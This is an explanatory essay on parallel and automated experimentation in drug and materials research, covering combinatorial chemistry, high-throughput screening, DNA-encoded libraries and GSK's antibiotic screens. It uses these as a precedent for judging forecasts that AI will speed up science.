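# High-throughput and automated experimentation as a precedent for parallelized science

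## What parallel experimentation is and how its results are judged

Parallel experimentation is the practice of running many experiments at once. Laboratories do this by automation (robots handle the samples), miniaturization (each test shrinks to a drop of liquid, so thousands fit on a bench) or pooling (many candidates share one vessel, and the experimenter works out afterwards which had the effect). Chemists, biologists and materials scientists began using it on a large scale in about 1990, mostly to find new drugs and materials faster.

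*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), an analysis of decision-making in drug research, gives several examples of steps that have become much faster or cheaper. The number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing is more than a billion times faster than it was in the 1970s. Yet the research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, a trend known as Eroom's law.

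This record matters now because forecasts that AI will speed up science often depend on the same expectation that more and cheaper experiments will bring more discoveries. Early results from AI in drug development don't settle whether they will. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small drug companies passed the first phase of human trials, well above the rate for comparable programs without AI. Roland also reports that the AI-enabled programs did no better than their peers in the second phase and that success rates across the industry had not changed.

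### Discovery as a search

Much experimental discovery is a search through a very large set of possibilities. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design*, a review of computational methods, puts the number of drug-like molecules with up to 30 atoms between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴. A laboratory that tested a million molecules a day would need about 270 billion years to test 10²⁰ of them. Researchers therefore make or collect a sample of candidates, run a cheap test on all of them, and put the best through slower and more expensive tests.

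Drug research has terms for this procedure that also apply in other fields. A library is the collection of compounds or materials to be tested. An assay is a standardized test that scores each candidate, and throughput is the number of candidates a laboratory makes or tests per unit of time or money. A hit is a candidate that scores well in the first screen. A lead is a hit that has held up in further testing and looks worth developing. Attrition is the loss of candidates through failure at successive stages.

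Suppose a library holds 100,000 compounds, of which 100 block a certain protein. An assay detects 80% of those 100 and wrongly passes 1% of the rest, which yields 80 true hits and 999 false ones. The assay's positive predictive value, meaning the share of hits that are true, is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. A more careful test of those 1,079 hits then keeps 90% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. This leaves 72 true hits and about 50 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 59%.

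Scannell and Bosley write the general rule as a product. Start with the ratio of good to bad candidates in the library. At each stage, multiply it by the true positive rate (the share of good candidates that pass) divided by the false positive rate (the share of bad candidates that pass):

ratio after two stages = (good ÷ bad) × (TPR₁ ÷ FPR₁) × (TPR₂ ÷ FPR₂)

In the example this is 1/999 × 80 × 18, or about 1.44, which is the ratio of 72 to 50. Throughput does not appear in the formula, so if the laboratory doubles its library with compounds of the same average quality, it gets twice as many true hits and twice as many false ones, and the positive predictive value stays at 7%.

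Higher throughput can still help indirectly by letting a laboratory be more selective. As Scannell and Bosley point out, an experimenter who can screen a thousand candidates for each one kept can require a score in the top thousandth, compared with the top hundredth if only a hundred can be screened. The benefit of the stricter cutoff depends on the assay's predictive validity, meaning how well its ranking of candidates matches their ranking on the outcome that matters.

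That outcome is usually far removed from the experiment. The "good" compounds in the example block a protein in a dish, which doesn't show that they will make a patient better. In practice, researchers judge each stage of drug research by how its candidates do in the next stage, which is itself only a stand-in for that outcome. Only the few candidates that succeed in human trials reach the regulator. A screen can therefore look successful for years because its hits do well in the next test, yet add nothing to the number of drugs that work.

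### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually starts from a target, the molecule in the body, most often a protein, that the drug should act on. The evidence for a target may come from genetics. *Principles of early drug discovery* (Hughes, Rees and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of NaV1.7, a channel in nerve cells. Some people with mutations in it feel no pain and others feel too much, which makes it an obvious target for a painkiller. Researchers then try to validate the target, for instance by breeding mice that lack it. Mice without a receptor called P2X7 do not develop the heightened sensitivity that normally comes with inflammation or nerve damage, which is good evidence for the receptor's role in mice but only some evidence for its role in people.

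Next the team builds an assay and screens a library. In industry the assay runs in plastic plates with 384 or 1,536 wells, each holding as little as a few microlitres, and robots may work through 200 plates a day. A typical industrial project screens between 200,000 and more than a million compounds. Many apparent hits are spurious. Some compounds interfere with the signal the assay measures. Others have decayed in storage, and the activity disappears when chemists make a fresh sample. Hughes and colleagues therefore reserve the word "hit" for a compound whose activity survives a retest, a stricter usage than the one above.

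From here the work slows down. Chemists make variants of the best hits to turn them into leads, then, in a stage called lead optimization, adjust the leads until they have a compound fit to give to a person. In one project that Hughes and colleagues describe, the early hits acted strongly on their target receptor but also inhibited 30 of the 63 other receptors and transporters in a test panel. Changing one part of the molecule removed most of this unwanted activity. However, the improved compounds acted on hERG, a heart channel whose inhibition can be dangerous, and rats absorbed them poorly by mouth. Further rounds of chemistry reduced both problems, and one new compound reached the bloodstream well after oral dosing in rats and dogs. Such projects test hundreds of compounds to arrive at one or two candidates, and several of the measurements require live animals.

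Before any human trial in the United States, the developer must submit animal and toxicity data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator. Three phases of trials follow, which the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, sets out:

- Phase I gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, healthy volunteers or patients, over several months, to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects.
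- Phase II gives it to as many as several hundred patients for up to two years, to look for signs of efficacy and for further side effects.
- Phase III enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, to establish whether the drug helps them.

If the results are good enough, the developer applies for approval.

A 2010 model by Paul and colleagues gives widely used estimates of how many projects survive each step, based on data from 13 large companies and internal figures from the drug maker Eli Lilly. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020), a review of such studies, lists the pass rates. The last column below follows from these rates by division.

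| Stage | Share that pass | Projects entering per drug launched |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 80% | 24.3 |
| Hit to lead | 75% | 19.4 |
| Lead optimization | 85% | 14.6 |
| Preclinical tests, including animals | 69% | 12.4 |
| Phase I | 54% | 8.6 |
| Phase II | 34% | 4.6 |
| Phase III | 70% | 1.6 |
| Submission to launch | 91% | 1.1 |

The heaviest loss comes in Phase II, when a drug first has to show some effect in a fair number of patients. Screening directly affects the top row. On these figures, a screen so good that every target yielded a hit would cut the number of projects needed per drug from about 24 to 19. Raising the Phase II pass rate from 34% to 50% would cut it to between 16 and 17. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of screening, since better hits might also do better in later stages, which was part of the hope. Screening also takes up little of the total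 development time. A large screen takes weeks, while Hughes and colleagues put the whole path from idea to launch at 12 to 15 years.

All of these rates are uncertain. Hughes and colleagues estimate that only 10% of industrial small-molecule projects produce a candidate for trials and that one candidate in ten reaches the market, which implies 100 projects per drug rather than 24. Part of the gap may be due to differences in what companies count as a project. The FDA gives a Phase III pass rate of 25–30%, but most of the studies Kimmitt and Vieira review find 50–70%.

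Estimates of the overall failure rate in human trials agree more closely. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden et al., 2026) defines clinical attrition as the share of drugs entering Phase I that never win approval, and uses published studies to estimate it at about 91% for the 2010s. It attributes roughly 77% of failures to biology, mainly drugs that did not work or were not safe, and the rest to commercial and other reasons. Several of its authors belong to organizations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it, so its conclusion that animal tests predict poorly deserves some caution. Its attrition figure, however, is close to what industry studies report.

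### From composition to product

New materials go through a comparable process. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), a plan to speed up this process, divides it into seven stages: discovery, development, optimization of properties, design of the system that will contain the material, certification, manufacturing and deployment. All seven typically take 10 to 20 years. Lithium-ion batteries, for example, went from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide use in the late 1990s.

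A researcher can measure the conductivity or hardness of a new composition in an afternoon, and can measure hundreds side by side. But a manufacturer also needs to know how the material will behave in a particular device after years of use, and nobody can certify a part until the system it belongs to has been designed. When the plan appeared, calculation was little help in predicting long-term behavior. The National Science and Technology Council observed that researchers could measure the vibrations of atoms over picoseconds but could not predict from them how a material would wear over years. Different teams, often at different institutions, handled successive stages of development, and the later teams' findings seldom reached the people choosing compositions.

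### Parallel, automated and algorithm-directed experiments

Running experiments in parallel, automating them, and choosing them by algorithm can each occur without the others, though discussions of laboratory automation tend to conflate them. A technician who fills 96 wells with a hand pipette is running experiments in parallel without a robot. A robot that works through the night on one sample at a time is automated but not parallel. An algorithm can pick the next experiment for a person to carry out by hand. *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a paper on autonomous laboratories, mentions an intermediate case called CAMEO, in which software chose what to measure on a set of existing materials, but the loop did not include making them.

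According to the paper, longer operating hours raise throughput without making each experiment more informative, whereas a better rule for choosing experiments reduces the number needed. If a blind search takes 1,000 experiments, a machine that runs ten at a time finishes in a tenth of the time but still uses materials for 1,000. An algorithm that finds the same answer in 100 experiments saves materials as well as time.

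A self-driving lab tries to get both savings. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes its cycle: the system represents current knowledge, selects an experiment, translates it into machine instructions, runs it, and analyses the data before choosing again. Ordinary robotic laboratories, by contrast, carry out operations that people have fixed in advance. Choosing well conflicts somewhat with working in parallel, because when a hundred experiments start together, none can be chosen using the results of the others. The cycle also optimizes whatever the instruments measure. If that measurement is a poor guide to performance in a patient or a product, the algorithm will find high-scoring candidates more efficiently, but they may be no more useful than earlier ones.

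### Three levels of output

In every field that has tried parallel experimentation, one can count its results at three levels. The lowest is experiments per dollar, such as how many compounds a laboratory can test or how many letters of DNA it can read for a given sum. The second is intermediate products, such as compound libraries, genome sequences, protein structures and materials with one promising measurement. The highest is final products in use, meaning drugs that patients take, diagnostic tests that doctors order, and materials in goods that people buy.

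Counts at the lower levels are available early and tend to overstate progress. Scannell and Bosley cite a finding that management targets for the quantity of research activity, rather than the quality of decisions, have sometimes been counterproductive in drug companies. Intermediate products can still be valuable in themselves. A protein structure may teach biologists a good deal even if it never leads to a drug, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a method's scientific value because it has disappointed as a source of medicines. But investors and governments were usually promised medicines and products, so that promise has to be checked at the top level.

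The top level is also the hardest to interpret. The numbers are small. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them only in China, and such a count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a cure. Much of what affects the count happens outside the laboratory. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), the median length of clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, with slow patient enrollment and gaps between trials among the causes. Screening robots don't directly affect either. The delay also means that nobody can judge a method fairly for a long time. Drugs take 12 to 15 years to go from idea to launch, so a screening technique that companies adopted in 1995 could not have shown up in drug approvals much before 2007.

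## Combinatorial chemistry in the drug industry

Combinatorial chemistry makes many compounds at once by joining a limited set of building blocks in every possible combination. Drug companies took it up in the early 1990s, when screening machines could test compounds much faster than chemists could make them. *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (Dormán, 2022) puts a traditional chemist's output at 40 to 50 new compounds a year. Genome research also seemed likely to reveal 1,000 to 3,000 new drug targets, and each would need compounds to test against it.

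### A million compounds from 300 reactions

Combinatorial chemistry grew out of solid-phase synthesis, which Robert Merrifield introduced in 1963 for making peptides (short chains of amino acids). The chemist anchors the first building block to tiny resin beads, then adds a large excess of the second block so that nearly all the anchored molecules react. The growing molecule stays on the bead, so the chemist can rinse away the leftovers before adding the third block. A final reagent cuts the finished molecule off the bead.

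The Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka worked out how to do this for many compounds together. His method, split-and-mix synthesis, dates from a document he had notarized in 1982, which *Combinatorial technology revitalized by DNA‐encoding*, his later account of the invention, quotes. He proposed making peptides as mixtures of hundreds or thousands and screening the mixtures directly. With 100 building blocks and three steps, the procedure runs as follows:

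1. Divide the beads among 100 vessels and attach a different building block in each. This gives 100 compounds.
2. Mix all the beads and divide them among 100 vessels again, so that every vessel contains all 100 first blocks. Add a different second block to each vessel. There are now 100 × 100, or 10,000, compounds.
3. Mix, divide and add a third block in the same way, which gives 1,000,000 compounds.

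The chemist has run 300 coupling reactions. Making the same compounds separately would take three million reactions, or just over one million if the chemist kept and reused every intermediate. A fourth round would add 100 reactions and bring the library to 100 million compounds.

Each bead passes through one vessel per round and so carries copies of a single compound, but nothing on the bead shows which. One solution is to leave the last 100 vessels unmixed, so that each holds 10,000 compounds that share a known third block. The chemist tests these 100 pools, remakes the best one as 100 smaller pools that differ in their second block, tests those, and then makes and tests the 100 compounds in the best smaller pool individually. This takes 300 assays instead of a million. However, a pool's score is the combined effect of everything in it, so many weak compounds can outscore one strong one.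 Dormán recalls that identifying the active compounds remained seriously difficult.

Incomplete reactions add to the confusion. Suppose each coupling works at 90% of the sites on a bead, and the unreacted sites stay open to the next block. After three steps, 73% of the molecules (0.9³) have all three blocks, 24% lack one, and 3% lack two or more. At 80% per step, only 51% are complete.

The by-products matter more than one would expect from these percentages, because they are spread over fewer structures. A molecule missing its first block is the same whichever of the 100 first blocks it should have had, so 100 different sets of beads produce identical copies. At 90% yield, 8.1% of all molecules lack only the first block and are divided among 10,000 structures, while the 72.9% that are complete are divided among a million. Each of these by-products is therefore about 11 times as abundant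 in the full mixture as any one intended compound, and an apparent hit may come from a by-product instead.

### What the industry expected

Pharmacopeia, one of the companies that formed around the technology, told BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, that it was developing ways to make "enormous pools of pharmaceutically relevant compounds." The company said its scientists could prepare tens of millions of small molecules and screen them in a few days. By June 1994 it had raised $10.3 million in a second round of venture financing, according to BioCentury's *Pharmacopeia's Drug Discovery Model* (1994). Its president, John Chabala, argued that drug discovery was changing and that companies would win by getting more from their research with fewer people and at lower cost.

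Established companies were persuaded too. Brown reported in *Drug, Biotech Firms Beginning To Embrace Combinatorial Chemistry* that industry leaders expected faster product discovery and were already retraining chemists. In 1995 the British drug maker Glaxo bid for Affymax, a California company that could make and screen millions of compounds. BioWorld reported that the offer was 67% above the previous day's share price, although Affymax had lost $14.2 million in nine months on revenue of $16.2 million. Glaxo's Richard Sykes called Affymax "a leading molecule discovery center in the biopharmaceutical industry."

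Some expectations went further. Umesh Desai, a medicinal chemist quoted in Otrompke's *Medicinal chemistry makes a comeback*, remembers the industry saying it should be able to produce a molecule every two months. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe recalls someone seriously trying to convince him that combinatorial methods would replace his whole profession. Even in 2001, *Combinatorial chemistry. Facing the challenge of chemical genomics* said drug discovery was focused on replacing the sequential approach with the most effective parallel one.

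Combinatorial chemistry delivered the promised increase in compounds. Scannell and Bosley estimate an 800-fold rise, which would take a chemist who traditionally made 40 to 50 compounds a year to 32,000 to 40,000. According to *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery*, many large firms closed their natural-product programs in the 1990s and early 2000s and disbanded or sold their collections of extracts. They had come to see natural products as slow to develop and hard to synthesize, and combinatorial chemistry as a better source of compounds for screening.

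### Why the libraries produced so few leads

Lowe writes that one screening campaign after another failed. Hit rates were significantly lower than for the collections that companies' own chemists had built up. Many of the hits failed on retesting because the samples were impure. Suppliers often delivered several compounds in each well, which they had at first advertised as an advantage.

The libraries were also much less chemically diverse than their size suggested. Dormán explains that most suppliers used the same few easy reactions and so produced similar collections, full of flat molecules that closely resembled one another. Screening a million such compounds might test only a few distinct ideas about what could bind to a protein.

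Adding many worse compounds to a library can leave a laboratory worse off. In the earlier example, 100 of the library's 100,000 compounds were good. If the laboratory adds 900,000 combinatorial compounds with a tenth the proportion of good ones, the same assay finds 152 true hits instead of 80, but false hits rise from 999 to nearly 10,000. The positive predictive value drops from 7% to 1.5%, and chemists have about nine times as many hits to check.

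Many of the real hits were poor starting points for a drug. David Rees, who promoted combinatorial chemistry at large drug companies before joining the biotechnology firm Astex, told Patricia Dimond of *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News* that the method tended to produce heavy, greasy molecules. They were heavy partly because the method joins smaller pieces together. Astex screens fragments of 150 to 200 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), and three pieces of that size weigh about 450 to 600 daltons when joined. Greasy, or lipophilic, molecules dissolve more readily in fat than in water, so they often dissolve poorly in the gut. They also often stick to proteins other than their target.

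In 1997 Christopher Lipinski, a chemist at the drug company Pfizer, published a rule of thumb for spotting such compounds, the rule of five. It predicts poor absorption by mouth when a compound has:

- a molecular weight above 500 daltons;
- a calculated logP above 5, meaning that it is over 100,000 times as concentrated in an oily solvent as in water when the two are in contact;
- more than 5 hydrogen-bond donors (hydrogen atoms attached to oxygen or nitrogen);
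- more than 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors (counted as oxygen and nitrogen atoms).

All the cutoffs are multiples of five, hence the name. Chemists usually tolerate one violation but become concerned if there are two. The rule concerns absorption, not whether a drug will treat the disease. It also has many exceptions. *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades* (Newman and Cragg, 2020) points to 26 drugs approved between 1981 and 2011 that break it, all based on natural-product structures.

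Companies began using software to apply such rules before making any compounds, and to remove near-duplicates from planned libraries. Small, well-designed libraries replaced the huge ones. Dormán dates the peak of publications on combinatorial chemistry to 2002–2003 and says that "combinatorial" later became taboo and that chemists renamed the technology "high-throughput synthesis." Astex, by contrast, screened a few hundred fragments and then built up the best ones using images of how they sat in the target protein.

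Affymax shows how far the market's opinion fell. Glaxo paid $533 million for the company. In March 2001, domain-b's *GlaxoSmithKline to sell-off Affymax* (2001) reported that the merged GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) expected about $400 million from a sale. Instead, Huggett reported for BioWorld, venture firms invested $51 million for a majority stake, and GSK kept 23%. Start Up's *The Resurrection of Affymax* (2001) described the deal as a "bargain-basement valuation."

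The drop in price overstates Glaxo's loss, because the 1995 purchase included 65% of Affymetrix, a successful maker of gene chips that had grown out of Affymax. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship program, the speaker recalls that the chips came out of a failed combinatorial project, in which Affymax spent millions trying to build arrays of candidate drugs with semiconductor manufacturing methods. Steve Fodor, then at Affymax, suggested using the technique for DNA, which has only four building blocks.

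### Counting the drugs

The best-known tally of results comes from David Newman and Gordon Cragg, who have classified newly approved drugs by origin in a series of reviews. In *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Last 25 Years* (2007), they found one drug approved anywhere since 1981 that had begun as a combinatorial compound, the Bayer cancer drug sorafenib, which US regulators approved in 2005. They concluded that the expected surge in productivity "has not materialized."

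Their 2020 review extends the count to September 2019 and covers 1,881 approved drugs, including vaccines and biological products. Its abstract counts two combinatorial drugs, about 0.1% of the total, and calls one of them "a little speculative." The main text lists three: sorafenib; ataluren, which the European Union approved in 2014; and vemurafenib, a cancer drug developed from fragment screening. The abstract counts vemurafenib separately.

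This category, however, covers only drugs whose original active structure came from a combinatorial library. If a company found a hit in a fungus or an old compound collection and then made 500 variants of it in parallel, the resulting drug would not count. Newman and Cragg describe combinatorial chemistry as "without par" for optimizing existing structures and say it helped to optimize many recently approved drugs, but they don't say how many. Their figures therefore can't show how many drugs would have come later, or not at all, without parallel synthesis. Even sorafenib is a borderline case, since Bayer's chemists began with a weak hit from a conventional screen and used parallel synthesis to improve it.

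Newman and Cragg could count only drugs whose origins companies had made public. They also had some reason to count strictly, since both had worked on natural products at the US National Cancer Institute and their reviews call for more natural-product research. The 2007 count also came early, given how long drugs take to develop. But by 2019 the libraries of the mid-1990s had had more than 20 years to produce drugs, and looser definitions seem unlikely to turn so small a number into the large number that investors had expected.

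Parallel synthesis worked better for improving leads than for finding them because variants of a compound that already binds the target are much more likely to be active than compounds chosen without that knowledge. A set of a hundred variants is also small enough for a chemist to make each one in its own vessel and purify it. Dormán reports that synthesis in solution and in separate vessels already dominated library production by 2000. Newman and Cragg cite a set of 96 related compounds that yielded a potent and selective inhibitor of the Cdc25 phosphatases, a family of enzymes.

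### DNA-encoded libraries

Chemists returned to very large mixtures once they had a better way to identify the molecules in them. In 1992, Sydney Brenner and Richard Lerner proposed that each molecule carry a DNA tag recording the steps of its synthesis. The synthesis is still split-and-mix, but after adding each building block the chemist also attaches a short piece of DNA that stands for that block, so after three rounds every molecule has a three-part barcode.

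To screen the library, researchers put the whole mixture in contact with a target protein and wash away whatever doesn't stick. They then copy the DNA tags on the remaining molecules many times and sequence them. Tags that make up a much larger share than before the screen point to compounds that bind. The method became practical only after DNA sequencing became routine. *A tailored CoA ligase–N-acyltransferase cascade for on-DNA amide bond formation*, a 2026 paper, puts the typical library at a million to a billion compounds and says that nearly all major drug companies use such libraries.

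The tags solve the identification problem but leave some older ones unsolved. A tag records which blocks the chemist added, so a molecule on which one reaction failed still carries the full barcode. The DNA also restricts the chemistry. Corrigan, Allinson and Docherty (2026), in *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space*, explain that the reactions need at least 20% water and must generally avoid strong acids and temperatures above 80°C. The reactions that work best tend to make flat molecules, which is one of the older problems. Corrigan and colleagues warn that extra rounds of synthesis bring more impurities and heavier products, and argue that the largest libraries are not necessarily the most useful.

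Several compounds that began as hits in these libraries have reached human trials or received clearance for them. Chemists modified the original hits first.

| Compound | Source of library | Target | Compounds screened | Clinical record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK2256294 | GSK | soluble epoxide hydrolase | about 900 million | Reached its target in two small Phase II trials, with trends toward benefit |
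| GSK2982772 | GSK | RIPK1 | 7.7 billion | Tolerable, but limited efficacy in inflammatory diseases |
| X-165 | X-Chem | autotaxin | over 200 million | FDA cleared it for Phase I in 2019 |
| AMG 193 (anvumetostat) | Amgen | PRMT5 | close to 100 million | Promising antitumor activity in Phase I; now in Phase II |

*Oncogenic activation of PIK3CA in cancers* traces another drug candidate, the cancer compound RLY-2608, to a DNA-encoded library. *Targeting PI3Kα with Small Molecules*, a 2026 review, reports that RLY-2608 showed potent antitumor activity in its Phase I trial. Clark, the chief scientific officer of X-Chem, which sells access to such libraries, says that one of the company's hits led to MOMA-341, a cancer compound in Phase I. X-Chem (2026) claims eight clinical candidates in all. Companies keep much of this information confidential, so a complete list isn't possible.

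GSK2982772, which came from the largest library in the table, was the clearest disappointment. It was potent and highly selective for RIPK1, so the screen and the chemistry had succeeded, but blocking RIPK1 did little for the patients in the trials. Corrigan and colleagues hope that wider use of the libraries will raise the clinical success rate. Wider use seems likely to produce more candidates, but finding more binders doesn't guarantee that more of them will work.

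Careful screen design seems to have mattered more for two of the cancer compounds. Some tumors lack a gene called MTAP, and a small molecule called MTA builds up in their cells. Amgen's *Driving Drug Design Using DNA Encoded Libraries* (2025) describes screening PRMT5 together with MTA to find a compound that would bind the protein strongly in those tumors and only weakly in normal cells. In the search that led to RLY-2608, researchers blocked the target protein's main binding site and looked for molecules that bound its mutant form more strongly than its normal form. Both teams used the first screen to select for compounds likely to act on tumor cells and spare healthy ones.

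Corrigan and colleagues' history of the field, published in September 2026, includes no approved drug from a DNA-encoded library. GSK reported the first clinical candidate in 2013, early enough for a successful drug to have reached the market, but most candidates are much newer. AMG 193, for example, entered trials in 2022. In May 2026, the investor tracking service BiopharmaWatch listed AMG 193's Phase II lung cancer trial with 61 participants and an expected completion date of November 30, 2026.

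## High-throughput screening and target-based drug discovery

High-throughput screening uses machines to test a large library of compounds in one assay. Combinatorial chemistry developed partly to supply these machines with compounds. According to the MacMillan Group (2024), a chemistry laboratory at Princeton, screening rose from at most 1,440 compounds a week in the mid-1980s to 72,000 a week by about 1989.

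According to *Patient-derived stem cells*, a review of drug discovery for brain diseases, companies wanted to test every theoretical compound against every human target. Even with only 100 million compounds, this would take up to 10¹² assays. In practice, a company picks one target and screens the library it owns.

### One screening campaign

Suppose a company wants to block an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, because the enzyme seems to drive a disease. Biologists insert the human gene for the enzyme into fast-growing cells, which make large amounts of the protein, and then purify it. They also need an assay simple enough for a robot to run. One common design uses a molecule that becomes fluorescent when the enzyme cuts it, so if a well stays dark, the compound in it may have blocked the enzyme.

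Some wells on every plate hold controls instead of library compounds. If a 384-well plate has 32 controls, 352 wells remain, and a library of a million compounds fills 2,841 plates. At 200 plates a day, the screen takes about two weeks. Plates with 1,536 wells and the same share of controls cut this to about four days.

Before starting, the team checks that a single measurement can tell a blocked enzyme from a working one. The usual yardstick is Z-prime, which Zhang, Chung and Oldenburg (1999), in *A simple statistical parameter for use in evaluation and validation*, introduced:

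Z′ = 1 − 3(σₚ + σₙ) / |μₚ − μₙ|

Here μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the signal in the positive controls, where the enzyme is fully blocked, and μₙ and σₙ are those of the negative controls, where it works normally. Suppose the negative controls average 1,000 units of fluorescence with a standard deviation of 50, and the positive controls average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Noise takes up 3 × 70, or 210, of the 900 units between the two means, so Z′ is 1 − 210/900, or 0.77. If both standard deviations doubled, Z′ would fall to 0.53. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, repeats the 1999 paper's guidelines that an assay is excellent if Z′ is between 0.5 and 1 and marginal if it is between 0 and 0.5, and that the two signals can overlap if it is below 0.

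Z-prime is calculated only from the controls, so a high value shows that the measurement is reliable, not that the library contains good compounds. Some evidence links a higher Z-prime to more hits. Medical Xpress (2020) reports a review by Lloyd of 75 published enzyme screens, in which the average hit rate was 0.22% at a Z-prime of 0.65 and 0.83% at 0.8. But the review covered only screens whose hits had gone on to the next stage, and an enzyme that is easy to measure may also be easy to block, so improving an assay wouldn't necessarily quadruple its hits.

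Robots then carry out most of the screening. *High-throughput drug library screening identifies colchicine as a thyroid cancer inhibitor* describes a small screen in Toronto that used much the same machinery, but with living cells instead of a purified enzyme. The cells sat in 384-well plates, with 40 microlitres of liquid in each well. The next day a robot used pins to transfer 200 nanolitres of each of about 5,200 compounds into the wells. After 48 hours the laboratory added a dye that shows how many cells are alive, and four hours later a plate reader measured every well.

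### Sorting the hits

If 100 of the million compounds in the library truly block the enzyme, a screen that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will produce 90 true hits and about 5,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the hits would be real. Detecting all 100 would add only ten true hits. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would help much more, leaving 90 true hits among about 590, or 15%.

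Repeating the test removes only some of the false hits. Some wells looked dark by chance, perhaps because a robot dispensed too little liquid. Other false hits come from compounds that interfere with the assay every time, for instance by absorbing the fluorescent light. Suppose each kind accounts for half of the false hits. A retest with the same error rates leaves 81 true hits, about 12 chance errors and all 2,500 interfering compounds, so still only about 3% of the hits are real. Applying the same pass rates twice would greatly overstate the share of real hits, because a compound that interferes once will usually interfere again.

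The team therefore needs a counter-screen, which retests the hits using a method that the same interference can't affect, such as one that measures the reaction without fluorescence. If this catches 95% of the interfering compounds and keeps 95% of the true hits, about 77 true hits and 125 false ones remain, raising the share of true hits to 38%. European Pharmaceutical Review also includes a selectivity screen in the usual sequence, to test whether hits act on other proteins. Chemists then choose which of the remaining hits to pursue. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* argues that projects with fewer resources may need stricter criteria for continuing with a hit.

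### Why companies moved to purified proteins

Before the 1980s, researchers mostly gave compounds to animals, isolated tissues or growing microbes and looked for a useful effect. This approach, called phenotypic screening, doesn't assume a target, and researchers often didn't know why a drug worked. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* notes that they usually worked out the mechanisms of early antibiotics later, often many years after approval. A commentary in Project Syndicate calls the phenotypic strategy "neither efficient nor intellectually satisfying."

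From the mid-1980s, gene cloning let companies produce human proteins in bulk and test compounds on them instead of on the animal versions. The assays measured how much of a compound was needed to block the target, which gave chemists a clear number to lower. If a project failed, the company had at least tested a definite hypothesis about the disease.

Tests on purified proteins also suited automation. The Toronto screen tested compounds at 5 micromoles per litre, or about 80 billionths of a gram per well for a typical drug-sized molecule. A single dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram for a 250-gram rat takes 2.5 milligrams, about 30,000 times as much. The rat also needs housing and days of observation, whereas many enzyme reactions finish within an hour.

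Purified proteins also give cleaner signals. The University of Arizona's *Assay Readiness / Zprime* reports that biochemical assays regularly reach a Z-prime of 0.8 to above 0.9. The university's screening center normally requires 0.5 for biochemical assays but accepts 0.4 for cell assays. A company that chose assays by Z-prime would therefore tend to prefer purified proteins, even when a noisier cell assay better resembled the disease. Natural products fared badly for a related reason. *Pre-fractionated Microbial Samples*, a paper from the drug company Wyeth, explains that companies often designed automated screens for pure synthetic compounds, whereas a crude microbial extract contains tens to hundreds of compounds.

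Testing a compound on purified enzyme leaves out much of the biology. The compound doesn't have to get into a cell, and there is no cell to pump it out or compensate for the blocked enzyme. Companies expected to deal with these problems later, during lead optimization, but for antibiotics this plan mostly failed.

### GSK's search for new antibiotics

Antibiotics looked like a good case for the target-based approach because, after scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, companies could search whole genomes for proteins that bacteria need and people lack. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns between 1995 and 2001. In 67 of the campaigns, GSK screened compounds against isolated targets, and in the other three it used whole bacteria.

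The 70 campaigns produced five leads, a success rate of 7%, and none of the five had become an approved drug by the 2007 review. Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, compared this rate with an industry average of 80% across all diseases. The pass rates in Paul and colleagues' model imply a benchmark of 60%, which would have given GSK 42 leads.

The screens found compounds that blocked bacterial enzymes, but many had little effect on living bacteria. *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Staphylococcus aureus RnpA* concludes from GSK's experience that potent enzyme inhibitors often can't cross the bacterial cell wall, and that chemists often can't modify them to do so. Many bacteria also have pumps that expel foreign molecules. Making a compound bind more tightly to the enzyme doesn't solve either problem, and the changes that help it enter the cell may weaken that binding.

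Shaw, a speaker at a National Academies workshop on antibiotic resistance, said that activity against an enzyme and activity against bacteria were "often not linked," and that compounds frequently killed bacteria through general toxicity. Shaw also faulted the combinatorial libraries, which chemists had usually designed for other diseases. This mattered more for antibiotics than for most drugs because, as Vallance pointed out, antibiotics have to reach very high concentrations in the body without harming the patient.

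The choice of targets may also have been a mistake. *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery* (Silver, 2023) lists the targets of successful antibiotics that doctors give alone for infections inside the body. Penicillin and its relatives block several proteins at once. Tetracyclines and several other classes bind the RNA in ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, and daptomycin attacks the cell membrane. Genome searches, by contrast, tended to find enzymes encoded by single genes, and bacteria can sometimes become resistant to a drug that targets such an enzyme through a single mutation.

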